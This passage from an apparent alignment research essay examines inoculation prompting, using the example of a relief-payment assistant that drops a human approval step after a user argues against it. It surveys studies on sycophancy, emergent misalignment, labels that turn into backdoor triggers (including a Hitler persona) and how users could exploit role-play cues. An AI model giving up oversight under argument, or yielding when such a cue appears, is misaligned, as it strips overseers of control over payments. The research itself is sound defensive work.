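The sketch assumes that training fully succeeds, so that $b_s$ reaches $T^*$, the level of the trait that the data reward. It then defines the share of the change that carries over to plain prompts:

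$$k = \frac{b_0 - a_0}{b_s - a_s}.$$

When $k = 1$, everything the model learns under the instruction also appears without it. When $k = 0$, none of it does. Putting the two together gives

$$b_0 - a_0 = k\,(T^* - a_s).$$

The bracket is the amount of the trait in the data minus the amount the instruction already brings out. If the two are equal, training adds none of the trait. If the instruction brings out more of the trait than the data contain, the bracket is negative, and training should leave the model with less of the trait than it started with.

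In the relief example, suppose the trait is the probability of sending the money, with $a_0 = 0.02$, $a_s = 0.60$, $T^* = 0.95$ and $k = 1$. The gap is $0.95 - 0.60 = 0.35$, so the probability under the plain prompt would rise from 0.02 to 0.37, compared with 0.21 in the calculation with logits. Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that $k$ depends on the scale used for the trait, so neither number is a forecast.

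The formula also applies to traits the developer wants to keep, so an instruction can stop the model from learning them. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on replies that were both playful and brief, with an instruction to be brief. The model learned nearly all of the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. When they used empathetic and playful replies with an instruction to be playful, the model failed to learn either trait. Playful replies tend to be empathetic, so the instruction had already brought out both.

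Something similar could happen with yielding transcripts. Near the end, the relief assistant does one thing right when it takes seriously the user's point that delay leaves families without food. A label telling it to be swayed by the user would probably also elicit that attentiveness, so training would teach less of it.

Across 32 measurements in this small test, $k$ was usually close to 1 and somewhat lower for large changes, so most of what GPT-4.1 mini learned under the instruction carried over to plain prompts. But the test measured style traits such as optimism and confidence, and $k$ could be quite different for a decision about a payment.

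### Other explanations

Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that part of the apparent protection comes from tying behaviour to the presence of the training prompt. If the same sentence precedes every training example, the model can learn to show the trained behaviour only when it sees that sentence. Inoculation then appears to work when the model is tested without the sentence, whatever the sentence means.

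In several of the seven set-ups examined from the two papers on inoculation prompting, instructions unrelated to the data also suppressed some of what the model learned. For example, an instruction that gave the model the persona of a chess player partly suppressed broad misalignment after training on bad medical advice. Irrelevant instructions had no such effect in the experiment with Spanish and capitals.

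Riché and Warncke also replaced the single instruction with many rewordings, so that no fixed sentence could serve as a cue. The wanted traits often came back at test time, but the unwanted ones usually did too. They still think that where inoculation prompting works well, it acts mainly on the unwanted trait. How much of the rest of the effect comes from the fixed sentence seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

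An instruction may also work by making the model behave worse than the training data. Suppose the label makes the relief assistant ready to send every outstanding batch and switch off the approval system, while the transcript shows it sending only one batch. Training would then pull the model back toward restraint, and the bracket in the formula would be negative. This might explain why a sentence about a malicious, evil assistant worked on data about odd musical tastes, even though such tastes are not evil.

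This explanation would also fit a result from Wichers and colleagues, who added their instructions to clean data, in which the replies did not misbehave, and found no significant loss of performance on the tasks. Under an instruction to cheat, an honest solution is better behaviour than the model would be likely to produce, so training on it should do no harm. But the model may also have simply learned to ignore the instruction. On the Reddit data, training on clean examples with the instruction did make the model worse at following instructions in general.

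These accounts lead to different advice for developers. If lower surprise matters most, the label should make the transcript's exact reply as likely as possible. If overshooting matters, an exaggerated label could be better than an accurate one. If the model is mostly learning a cue, the wording hardly matters, but the model may do the useful payment work, as well as the yielding, only when the cue is present.

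### What happens during training

*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of these explanations. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,681 malicious answers to ordinary questions, then used another model to score the trained model for evil from 0 to 100. It scored 91.7 when trained without an inoculation prompt and 1.7 when trained with one fixed instruction to be malicious.

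A neutral instruction and a random sentence barely helped, and models trained with them kept 95% and 97% of the unprotected score. Both should have worked if any fixed text could serve as the cue. Instructions that asked for sycophancy gave scores from 12.1 to 84.0, a range that is hard to explain with any simple account.

Grant and colleagues then measured surprise directly. Before training, the model's average loss per token on the malicious answers was 3.703. Instructions asking for malice lowered it to 3.358, while neutral instructions raised it to 3.831, as the surprise account predicts. The drop is only about 9% per token, but it adds up over a whole answer.

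Preventative steering, a related method, can protect a model even when it raises the loss, so lower loss alone cannot explain protection. Researchers add a fixed vector associated with the trait to the model's internal activity during training and remove it afterwards. At the strength Grant and colleagues mainly used, this raised the loss to 3.968 but still cut the evil score to 33.3.

They also looked at the gradient, which determines how training changes the model. Without protection, it pushed the model's internal activity toward evil, with an average alignment of 0.0122 on a scale from −1 to 1. Steering reversed the push, giving an average of −0.0214. With instructions to be malicious, the average was close to zero, at 0.0023.

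That is some evidence against the instruction making the model overshoot, because if it did, training should push the model away from evil. But adding the reported shifts to the starting values gives a slightly negative push for five of the seven traits measured, including sycophancy and pirate speech, so overshooting may happen with some behaviours and not others.

Even so, this push does not seem to be what protects the model, and much of the instruction's effect occurs elsewhere in the network. Grant and colleagues removed the part of the gradient along the evil direction throughout one pass over the data. With the instruction in place, the evil score was 1.1, compared with 1.2 when they left the gradient alone. Without any protection, removing that part also made almost no difference, and the model still became evil.

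Two other tests fit the cue account better. All these models had been trained under the same system prompt, which the researchers replaced with Qwen's default at test time. One model had been trained with an instruction asking for malice, chosen at random from three for each example. Its evil score fell from 31.6 to 1.2, while the unprotected model's score fell by only 6.7 points. So part of the malice that remained in the protected model depended on the training system prompt, which had no malicious content.

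They also rewrote all the malicious answers in capitals. With a single instruction that asked for malice and didn't mention capitals, the model learned 2% of the capitalisation it would otherwise have learned. With a single instruction about capitals, its evil score was 18% of what it would otherwise have been. With the training settings of Tan and colleagues, the two figures rose to 39% and 79%, so the method can be fairly selective under some conditions and hardly selective under others.

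Most plausibly, lower surprise and cues work together. An arbitrary sentence doesn't become a cue, at least in these experiments, but a sentence that explains part of the data does, and it can then suppress much more than it describes. For the charity, the result could be an assistant that keeps the approval step but has learned little from forty turns of competent payment work. The developer kept the transcript for that work, so in that case deleting the transcript would have been simpler.

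Varying the label is a partial remedy. When Grant and colleagues drew from three instructions instead of using one, the model kept 51% of the capitalisation, but the evil score on the original data rose from 1.7 to 31.6, and it reached 75.7 with ten instructions. To choose the number of labels, a developer would have to test, without any label, how well the assistant handles payments and whether it waits for approval after a long argument.

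Labels also do little about a trait that a model already has. Grant and colleagues took a model that scored 34.3 for evil and continued training it on malicious answers. With a single instruction, the score fell by 8.7 points on average, 4.8 more than with continued training alone. For a model that started at 91.7, no set of instructions lowered the score by more than 1.6 points, while steering at its highest strength lowered it by 88.4.

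Many models already give in to argument, as the persuasion tests showed. If the charity's assistant drops the approval step for one in five persistent users before training, a label might stop the new transcripts from raising that rate, but it would probably stay at about one in five.

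## Wording the label: requested role-play or manipulation

A label protects a model partly by making the reply in the transcript less surprising, so its wording has to make a reply that gives up the approval step more likely. In some experiments, changing a single word in the label greatly changed how well it worked.

### Four labels for the relief transcript

The table compares the two labels from the original proposal with a bare description of the user and a statement about the model's character. "Before training" means before the developer fine-tunes the assistant on the yielding transcripts.

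| Label | Does it ask for the yielding? | Would the model yield before training? | Is it true of the transcript? | Are similar words common in real prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Play an assistant that agrees to keep a human approval step, then abandons the step when the user argues against it." | Yes | Probably, at least in words | It describes the events correctly, but nobody was acting | Yes |
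| "Let the user manipulate you in this conversation. Defend the human approval step at first, then give in to the argument against it." | Yes | Sometimes, but a cautious model may refuse | Only if the user was manipulating the assistant | Rare as a request, more common as a warning |
| "This user is manipulative." | No | Probably less often than with no label | Only if the user was manipulating the assistant | Fairly rare |
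| "You abandon human oversight when a user argues against it." | Indirectly | Uncertain | Yes, for this conversation | Rare |

Much of the table is guesswork, because a search in December 2026 found no test of these labels and no count of how often such words occur in real prompts. Experiments with other labels give the table some support.

The role-play request is probably the most dependable of the four. People often ask chatbots to play characters, and models often write things in character that they would not otherwise say. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that plain statements of a bad trait often brought out little of it, while asking the model to play a villainous advisor brought out more. But an assistant that agrees in character to skip the approval may still hesitate to use a working payment tool. The familiar wording also carries a risk, because a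 role-play label can later act as a trigger, as *Conditional misalignment* found.

The manipulation request is harder to get a model to follow, because developers train models to resist manipulation and some will refuse to be manipulated on request. Riché and colleagues tested a similar case, in which the model refused to produce hate speech even when the label instructed it to. Training with that label then failed to keep the model from learning hate speech. The charity's system prompt might also contain a line such as "Do not let users manipulate you", which uses the label's main word but gives the opposite instruction.

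The label "This user is manipulative" would probably make the model more careful, even though it seems to explain what happens next. Suppose it lowers the chance of sending the money from 2% to 1%. In the earlier single-logit calculation, training must then raise the logit by 7.54 to reach 95% under the label, compared with 6.84 without a label. If the whole change carried over to the plain prompt, the model would send the money about 97% of the time, slightly more often than if it had been trained on the unlabelled transcript. Training might also teach the model a very harmful lesson, which is to give in when it has recognised manipulation.

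However, a label doesn't have to specify the behaviour. In their experiment with a hidden trigger, Tan and colleagues used one label that said only that the model had "an unusual behaviour" when the user's prompt contained an unusual token, and it worked. A label that mentioned an unusual behaviour but not the token worked much less well. The third label might therefore work better if it described how the model reacts, for example "You give in when a user is manipulative."

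That would make it a statement about the model, like the fourth label. Models often treat such statements as instructions, and Tan and colleagues used "You always speak in Spanish" successfully. But "You abandon human oversight" is much broader than the events of the transcript. It could lead the untrained model to do worse things than send one batch, which would help if labels work by making the model show the behavior more strongly than the data does. It could also have very little effect if the model has learned a firm view of itself as supporting oversight.

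### Labels for sycophancy

The closest measured comparison comes from Wichers and colleagues, who trained Gemma 2B Instruct, a small chat model, on 1,000 examples about greatest common divisors. In each example, a user asks whether their answer is correct. It always is, and the model praises the user, agrees and works through the steps. They measured sycophancy by how often the trained model confirmed a wrong answer.

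Of the 16 labels tested, nine were about the user being right, such as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" or "(The above solution is correct.)". Most of these nine reduced sycophancy, both on the greatest common divisor task and on others, usually with a small loss of skill at finding the divisors. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" in the first example made it work much less well. An instruction to say that the user is correct also did poorly.

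The other seven labels were requests for praise or a gushing reply. Most of them left sycophancy unchanged or made it worse. They did make the trained model praise the user less, but it still agreed with wrong answers.

The LessWrong post *inoculate or reflect* gives exact rates for the same kind of task with a larger model, Qwen3-8B. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model agreed with wrong users 52.23% of the time. The rate was 5.19% after training with a label that told the model to praise the user and to agree whether or not the answer was correct. The model trained with the label disputed correct answers 14.7% of the time, close to the 13.2% before training, so it had not simply become contrary. These figures come from one training run on one model.

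*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* is much less encouraging. It rebuilt the task to prevent shortcuts, then tested 16 labels in two positions, with four training runs for each combination. Some labels greatly reduced agreement with users who were wrong. But whenever agreement fell by at least 10 percentage points, other failures replaced it: the model refused the task, gave no usable answer, kept the user's wrong answer while appearing to disagree, or never took a clear position. Under every condition, it gave a genuine correction in fewer than 0.6% of replies.

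The two results are hard to compare directly. *inoculate or reflect* excluded replies without a clear verdict from its sycophancy rate, so a model that dodged the question would not have looked sycophantic. But its model still agreed with most correct answers, so it was not entirely evasive.

Evasion would be a less serious failure in the charity example than in arithmetic, because an assistant that refuses to act leaves the approval step in place. But families would still wait for their money if the assistant never passed the batch to the approver. An assistant that defends the approval step and then sends the money without approval would resemble the model that seemed to disagree but kept the wrong answer.

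### Applying this to persuasion

The praise labels suggest that a label should name the act that matters. When the relief assistant gives up oversight, it tells the user "you're right", agrees that the approval step should go, and sends the money. Training with a label such as "Agree warmly with the user" might make the model less warm but still willing to send money without approval. The label "Send the next batch without approval when the user argues for it" names the act that the charity most wants to prevent.

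The difference between "behave" and "respond" may have a similar cause. "Respond" could mean only the words the model writes to the user, while "behave" could also cover how it decides what to do. Wichers and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they treat the result as a sign that the method can be brittle. The charity's developer should try both "Behave as if the user has persuaded you" and "Reply as if the user has persuaded you" before choosing one.

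"(The above solution is correct.)" is harder to fit into the comparison of the four labels because it is a description and contains no request. In the experiment on restaurant reviews, where the data falsely linked ambiance to a high score, Wichers and colleagues found that describing the link worked better than telling the model to give higher scores. Descriptions seem able to work when they make the reply sensible. Saying that the user's answer is correct makes it sensible to agree, but saying that a user is manipulative doesn't make it sensible to send money.

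The closest translation would be "The user's argument is correct," which is risky for human oversight. In the maths task, the model can check a wrong answer and find that the label's condition doesn't hold. But a user who says that approvers make mistakes is right about that, and a model that finds the whole argument convincing would already be in the situation the label describes. Training would have linked giving up oversight to finding an argument persuasive, while developers want models to preserve oversight even when an argument against it is persuasive.

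A safer label would be "The charity has cancelled the approval step for this conversation." This makes the payment legitimate for a reason unrelated to the argument. Without the label, the assistant has no such permission. A user could falsely claim that the charity has cancelled the step, so tests would have to include that claim.

The comparison with sycophancy is also limited because the model was always right to agree in the maths data. The harmful behaviour appeared only later, when users made mistakes. A transcript in which the model gives up human oversight already contains the harmful behaviour, so its label has to cover more, and a label that worked on Gemma may be too weak here.

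### Where to put the label

Researchers have put labels in the system prompt and in the user's message. In Wichers and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, the label came directly after the problem, so it could refer to "the above solution". *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that a label after the user's message reduced agreement most, by 20.9 percentage points on average and by up to 55.3 for a single label.

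These were short exchanges. In a long conversation, the label's position also determines which replies it affects, because a model reads text in order and a label can only influence what comes after it. A label in the system prompt covers everything the relief assistant says, including its first reply, in which it rightly defends the approval step. Asking for a behaviour tends to reduce how much of it the model learns, so a label that includes "Defend the human approval step at first" could weaken a lesson the developer wants to keep. The role-play label has the same problem, since it makes the defence part of the performance too. The loss is probably small if the assistant already supports oversight, but it is avoidable.

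The developer could instead put the label just before the reply in which the assistant gives in. The earlier replies would then train the model in the ordinary way, and the label would be close to the decision it explains. But if the label goes in the user's message, the request to give in would appear to come from the person arguing with the assistant. That could teach the assistant to give in when users ask it to. Some chat formats let a developer insert an instruction partway through a conversation, which would avoid the problem.

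It may be unclear where the assistant starts to yield. Suppose it first agrees that approvers make mistakes, two turns later says that small batches may not need approval, and two turns after that sends the money. The first reply is fine because approvers do make mistakes. The second already weakens the approval step without the charity's permission, so the label belongs before the second reply.

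When in doubt, the developer should probably err on the side of putting the label too early. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) studied datasets in which a small group of clean examples had ordinary prompts and a large group of mixed examples had a label. They then deliberately missorted some examples. When bad replies slipped into the unlabelled group, the bad behaviour showed up much more often under prompts that didn't ask for it. Wrongly labelling clean replies changed little. Their method repeated the clean examples several times during training, which would have made bad replies in that group more damaging. They also sorted whole examples, so the result may not hold for single turns.

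Sometimes the developer needs no label. If the assistant gives in only at the very end, the developer can cut the transcript just before that point and keep the forty turns of payment work. Leaving the last replies out of the loss has the same effect. A label is useful when the good and bad parts are hard to separate, for example when the assistant skips the approval and then spends another twenty turns correctly fixing failed payments.

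### One label or many

A single fixed label can become a cue for everything the model learns. Riché and Warncke trained a model on French answers written in capitals, with one fixed label asking for capitals, and the model learned almost none of the French. When they used many rewordings of the label, the model learned the French but still not the capitals.

Rewording usually weakened the label's protection. It eliminated the label's effect on broad misalignment with insecure code, and removed most of the effect with a dataset of cheating on simple tasks. Since Grant and colleagues also saw protection weaken with as few as three wordings, a developer who cares most about the approval step could start with one. If the trained assistant then handles payments badly without the label, a second run with two or three wordings would show how much skill returns and whether more yielding comes with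 it.

Wichers and colleagues kept their labels as simple as possible so that the skills learned in training would carry over to prompts without the label. A paragraph-long label about the charity, the approvers and the user's motives might describe the transcript better, but it would also make the training prompt less like the prompts the assistant receives in use.

### Choosing between candidates

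To compare labels, the developer can cut each transcript just before the assistant gives in, add a candidate label and have the current assistant write the next reply. The developer should connect the payment tool to a test account. The developer can then collect 200 replies under each label, count how often the assistant sends a payment, and discard any label that doesn't lead to payments more often than the plain prompt.

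This count can miss rare behaviour. Even if the assistant never sends the money in 200 tries, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%. It therefore helps to measure how much the label raises the probability of the transcript's actual reply, especially the tokens of the payment command.

In Wichers and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, every label that brought out no additional sycophancy before training failed to protect the model. But three labels that brought out a lot of it also worked poorly, which is partly why the sycophancy a label brought out was only moderately correlated with the protection it gave. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that this kind of measurement only weakly predicted the effects of individual labels. Measuring how much sycophancy labels bring out before training is therefore more useful for rejecting labels than for ranking them.

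Testing how much bad behavior a label brings out before training can lead a developer to reject a good label. When Wichers and colleagues trained Mixtral on solutions that cheated, one of their labels, a worked example of cheating, brought out no cheating beforehand but still protected the model well. A developer with enough computing power might keep one label that fails this test in the final comparison.

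The developer should also check what each label does to the assistant's payment work. Let $g_0$ be the untrained assistant's accuracy under the plain prompt, $g_s$ its accuracy with the label, and $G^*$ the accuracy shown in the transcripts. In the mathematical sketch by Wichers and colleagues, where $k$ is the share of the change that carries over to plain prompts, the assistant learns the full skill only if

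$$g_s \le G^* - \frac{G^* - g_0}{k}.$$

Suppose payment accuracy is 0.70 before training and 0.95 in the transcripts. With $k = 1$, the full skill carries over to the plain prompt only if accuracy under the label is no higher than 0.70. If the label also includes a request for careful payment work and raises accuracy to 0.85, training adds only the remaining 0.10, and the assistant ends up at 0.80 under the plain prompt. With $k = 0.8$, the limit falls to about 0.64, so the label would have to make the assistant worse at payments than usual.

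These numbers are only illustrative, but Riché and Warncke describe the extreme case, in which the label asks for everything in the data. The model then has almost nothing left to learn, so the label suppresses good and bad behavior together. That can look like successful inoculation if nobody tests for the good behavior. A label for the relief transcript should mention the surrender and leave out the forty turns of work.

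After these checks, the developer can fine-tune small trial models with the two or three best labels. The tester should then run each trial model without any label, have a persistent user argue with it, and record whether the model sends the money, passes the batch to the approver or does neither. The tester should also give each model ordinary payments that involve no argument.

The assistant may refuse every label, so that none brings out any yielding. For such cases, Riché and colleagues propose first training an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to show the bad trait. They attach it during the main training and remove it afterwards. In three set-ups where labels could not bring out the unwanted behaviour, adapters suppressed it well, while labels were among the weakest methods. To use this method, the charity's developer would have to build a component whose only purpose is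 to give up oversight, but would never deploy it.

### Is the label dishonest?

Labeling the relief transcript as role-play would be inaccurate because the model sincerely gave up human oversight, and labeling it as manipulation might be inaccurate because the user may not have manipulated the model. A developer who wants honest models might reasonably object to training them on false accounts of what earlier models did.

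This objection also matters in practice, because researchers might later use the dataset to study how often models give up oversight and would find the cases labelled as role-play. A model trained on many such examples might also learn to treat sincere changes of mind as acting, or instructions in its training data as often fictional. Nobody seems to have tested whether training has these effects.

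A label sets a condition for training. Fine-tuning on the pair $(x', y)$ teaches the model to write $y$ when it receives $x'$, even if nobody ever sent $x'$ or received $y$ in answer to it. Similarly, a language teacher can use a rude letter that somebody sent in earnest as a model answer to the exercise "Write a rude letter", without claiming that it was written for the exercise. The developer can keep the original transcript, with a note of where it came from, and use only the relabeled copy for training.

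This reply works well for requests, which are neither true nor false, but less well for descriptions, which can be false. For example, "This user is manipulative" is wrong if the user was an impatient aid worker. The hidden-trigger experiment suggested that false descriptions may also protect less well.

The most accurate label may still not be the most protective. The original theory was that the label makes the instructions match the behaviour, so the model is still doing as it is told. In a comment under *Any guesses for what's going on in Wichers et al. 3.6.1?*, a member of the Wichers team now favours the idea that labels make the model go further than the data does. The label in *inoculate or reflect* fits this idea, since it was an instruction to agree with wrong answers and the data contained only right ones. If the commenter is correct, the most protective label for the relief transcript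 might describe an assistant that gives up every safeguard at the first complaint.

A developer who doesn't want to mislabel anyone could write: "An assistant in this conversation gave up an approval step after a user argued against it. Write its next reply." This label is accurate for every transcript in which the assistant gives in, whatever the user's motives, and it still asks the model to give up the approval step. An untrained model would probably comply, because reproducing a reply is a smaller step than being manipulated. But it might also treat the exercise as copying and learn less about payments, so this label needs to be tested like the others.

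## How the label can become a trigger for yielding

People who want a model to break its rules often present the request as a game or a story, while others try to manipulate the model more directly. If a developer trains the relief assistant to give up the approval step under a role-play or manipulation label, the assistant may learn to give up that step in the conversations where the charity most needs it to keep it.

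The strongest objection to the proposal is that the label can become a trigger for yielding. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) points out that an inoculation prompt is in plain English, so any user can easily bring the behaviour back. The user may not need to know the label, because "Let's pretend you're an assistant who trusts me" could be close enough.

Role-play is harmless in itself. The assistant can write a novelist a scene in which a machine stops waiting for its controllers. The charity loses control of its money only if the assistant keeps playing that role when using a real payment tool.

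With the manipulation label, the cue is more likely to be the charity's warning against manipulation, which the assistant would read in the system prompt of every conversation. A warning could plausibly trigger the behaviour it forbids, because something similar has happened in experiments.

### A role-play label that brought a persona back

*Conditional misalignment* contains the closest test of a role-play label. Its dataset mixes 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 questions share an unusual instruction about how to format the answer. After training on this data, GPT-4.1 sometimes takes on Hitler's persona when a prompt contains that instruction, and otherwise behaves normally.

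The researchers trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on the data with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked each copy for its name 1,000 times, with the formatting instruction present, and counted the answers that contained "Hitler". They did the same with copies trained without the label.

| System prompt in the test | Trained without the label | Trained with the label |
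|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | At most 1% in seven of ten copies |
| The label | 0% | Nearly 100% |
| "When roleplaying, be funny!" | 69% | From 0% to 90%, depending on the copy |

Inoculation failed in one of the ten copies, and the researchers excluded that copy from their remaining results. In the other nine, inoculation worked as long as the label was absent. When the researchers put the label back, the persona appeared about three times as often as it had without inoculation.

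Training with the label made it a trigger for the behaviour. In the copies trained without it, the same sentence removed the persona completely. A developer therefore can't detect this effect by trying a label on a model before training.

Other prompts also brought the persona back at substantial rates, including the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", and some that shared only a few words with the label. The copies differed a great deal even though the data and settings were the same, so a clean result from one training run would be weak evidence about the next.

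The effect on general behaviour was much weaker. Copies trained without the label gave bad answers to the standard questions about broad misalignment 11% of the time. Copies trained with the label did so 6% of the time without a system prompt and 13% of the time when the label was restored. An instruction to act as a helpful, honest and harmless language model also raised this rate significantly.

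In the relief example, the user's argument about fallible approvers corresponds to the formatting instruction, because it is the cue already present in the data. The label adds a second cue, a request to play a part. If the same pattern held, the assistant would resist the argument alone but give in when the request came with it. A tester who tried only the argument would see the assistant resist and conclude that the training had worked.

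A second label, which told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might, gave a cleaner result. No copy trained with it claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, or when the researchers deleted "well-known" or "20th-century" from the label. The full label brought the persona back in 90% of answers, and some paraphrases did so at lower but still substantial rates.

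This suggests that a more specific label may have fewer accidental triggers. By that reasoning, "Send the next batch without approval when the user argues for it" would be safer than a label that begins "Play an assistant", because ordinary users often write that phrase. But the evidence compares only two labels on one dataset, and the researchers present it as an illustration of how widely results can vary. With the second label, some prompts raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 13% without bringing Hitler back. A tester who checked only whether the assistant skipped approvals could miss this kind of damage.

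### Harmless prompts as triggers

The same paper retested the insecure code data with the label "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Eight inoculated copies of GPT-4.1 became misaligned again under several harmless system prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". A prompt that encouraged the model to be politically incorrect had an especially strong effect. Across the prompts tested, up to 31% of answers were misaligned. The harmless prompts had no such effect on untrained GPT-4.1 or on copies trained on secure code.

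Tan and colleagues saw something similar when they first studied this label. Telling the inoculated model "You write secure code" could bring its misalignment back. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) cite this example in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*.

The forum summary of *Conditional misalignment* describes a milder version of the result in a model trained to answer trivia questions wrongly under a label that asked for obviously wrong answers. Without a system prompt, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. Under the label, 10.4% of its answers were misaligned, and under a prompt that asked for *obvious* answers, 2.4% were.

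These prompts look much like the ones businesses write. A charity could easily open its system prompt with "You are a truthful assistant", and that sentence could lead a model with the wrong training history to skip a human approval. The problem would be hard to diagnose, because someone investigating the skipped approval would be unlikely to suspect a request for honesty.

The label can become a trigger even when its wording varies. In one dataset, users give a legitimate reason for requesting insecure code, such as a course on computer security, and phrase it in many ways. Earlier work had found no broad misalignment in models trained on this dataset. *Conditional misalignment* put the test questions inside a similar classroom request, with a note that the answer would *not* intentionally contain errors. Seven copies of GPT-4.1 trained on the dataset then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of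 the time on average, but almost never when asked the plain questions.

GPT-4o's rate was only 0.3%, so the reason a user gives can become a trigger in one model but not in a closely related one.

### What the triggers have in common

Developers would like to predict the triggers because they can't test every possible prompt. The obvious predictor is similar wording, which Kwon and colleagues compared with a measure taken inside the model.

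Two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, were trained on five sets of bad advice on subjects such as medicine, finance and extreme sports. Every example carried a label describing a malicious, evil assistant. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the label. Less direct prompts, such as one about unusual tips, also raised the rate.

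Part of the 48.1% may come from the model simply following its prompt, since even a model without this training can behave badly when a prompt tells it to be malicious. Anyone who tests a yielding label should therefore run the same test on the assistant from before training, because the effect of training is the difference between the two results.

For each test prompt, Kwon and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity just before it began to answer, and measured how closely that activity matched the average on the labelled training examples. They also measured how similar the prompt's wording was to the label's. The table shows how well each measure ranked the prompts by how much of the behaviour they brought back, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship.

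| Behaviour and model | Internal activity | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Writing in capitals, 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Writing in capitals, 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The negative figures probably come from instructions not to use capitals, which share words with the label but mean the opposite. These opposite instructions seem to have been poor triggers in this experiment, unlike some in the Hitler experiment.

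The charity's developer could use this to decide what to test first. After training, they would run a few thousand real system prompts and opening messages through the assistant, find the ones that produce activity most similar to its activity on the labelled transcripts, and try the argument about approvers under each of those. This takes less work than holding a long argument under every prompt. But the evidence is a correlation in two small models from one family, and a prompt with low similarity could still be a trigger.

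Invented words do not necessarily solve the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used labels built around an artificial "quarantine" token. Prompts that negated the label, or replaced the token with English synonyms, often still brought out misaligned behaviour, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

The label can also become a trigger in other model families. In *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting*, Gautam and Shah trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on bad advice about extreme sports. Their label described a model that gives risky sports advice but is helpful, honest and harmless about everything else. The inoculated models almost never gave misaligned answers without the label, but when it was present, 28.9% to 40.4% of their answers were misaligned.

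Obedience is a weaker explanation here, because the label explicitly asks for good behaviour outside sports. A developer might hope to limit a yielding label in the same way, by adding "In all other respects, support human oversight". These results suggest that such a clause would not reliably contain the damage. (Gautam and Shah could largely remove the trigger with a short round of further training.)

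*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports more favourable results from three models with 6.9 billion parameters, two of which had gone through pretraining meant to make them better aligned. A strong inoculation prompt cut misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in all three, and some of the protection remained even when the test included the prompt. If training had only made the misalignment depend on the prompt, including it in the test should have removed all of the protection.

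A trigger leaves the model worse off than ordinary training in some cases but not in others. The Hitler persona was much more common under the label than it had been without inoculation. But in one of the trivia experiments in *Conditional misalignment*, the label triggered less misalignment in copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained with inoculation than in copies trained on the same data without it.

### How much harm a trigger could do

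Let $d$ be the rate at which the assistant gives up the approval step in ordinary conversations, $c$ the rate when a cue is present, and $s$ the share of conversations that contain the cue. The overall rate is

$$R = (1-s)\,d + s\,c.$$

Suppose the assistant yields in 1% of ordinary conversations and 30% of those with the cue, and that 5% of conversations contain the cue. Then

$$R = 0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.30 = 0.0245,$$

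or 2.45%. These numbers are invented, but they show how an average can mislead. A developer who saw 2.45% might think the problem small, yet anyone who supplies the cue faces an assistant that yields 30% of the time. If that person can start again after each refusal, and the attempts are independent, five attempts succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.7^5$, or about 83%. Without the cue, the figure is about 5%.

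A bad label can also lower the average. Suppose training without a label would make the assistant yield in 10% of all conversations. A label that reduced this to 1% in ordinary conversations would lower the overall rate, $R$, to 5.95% even if the assistant always yielded under the cue. The charity would make fewer mistaken payments in ordinary use, but anyone who knew the cue could make the assistant yield.

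The 5% figure is probably too low for conversations in which users argue about approvals. Most users of a payments assistant never do this, but many of those who do may use hypotheticals, games and invented roles. If the cue appears in 40% of these conversations, the assistant gives way in 12.6% of all such conversations.

A cue in the system prompt is even worse. If the cue is a line that the charity wrote, such as the warning against manipulation, then $s = 1$ and the overall rate is 30%. This would be easy to discover, though, if the developer tests the assistant with the charity's real system prompt.

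Changing the system prompt between training and testing can make a model look safer for reasons unrelated to the label. Riché and Warncke trained a model on insecure code under Qwen's default system prompt and tested it under "You are a helpful assistant." This model showed significantly less broad misalignment than one that had the same prompt in training and testing. They call a behaviour conditionalized when a pattern from training elicits it substantially more strongly than diverse prompts without that pattern do. To apply this definition, the developer has to measure both $c$ and $d$, neither of which can be read from a single average over ordinary traffic.

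### Why it matters who wrote the transcript

In the trivia experiments, the strength of the trigger also depended on whether the model in training wrote the training replies itself (on-policy data) or another model or a person wrote them (off-policy data).

The earlier example with a single choice shows why this could matter. Under the label, the untrained assistant sent the money 60% of the time. Suppose it writes many replies under the label and trains on all of them, with the label still in place. Each reply that sends the money pushes the logit up by 0.40, and each reply that waits pushes it down by 0.60. On average these cancel:

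$$0.60 \times 0.40 - 0.40 \times 0.60 = 0.$$

The same holds for whole replies. Because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to one,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x')}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x')\right] = 0.$$

A model that imitates an unfiltered sample of its own behaviour learns nothing new on average, including any new association with a cue. It learns when the developer selects which replies to keep. If the developer keeps only the replies that send the money, each one pushes the logit up by 0.40. The push would be only 0.05 if the model had yielded 95% of the time with the label.

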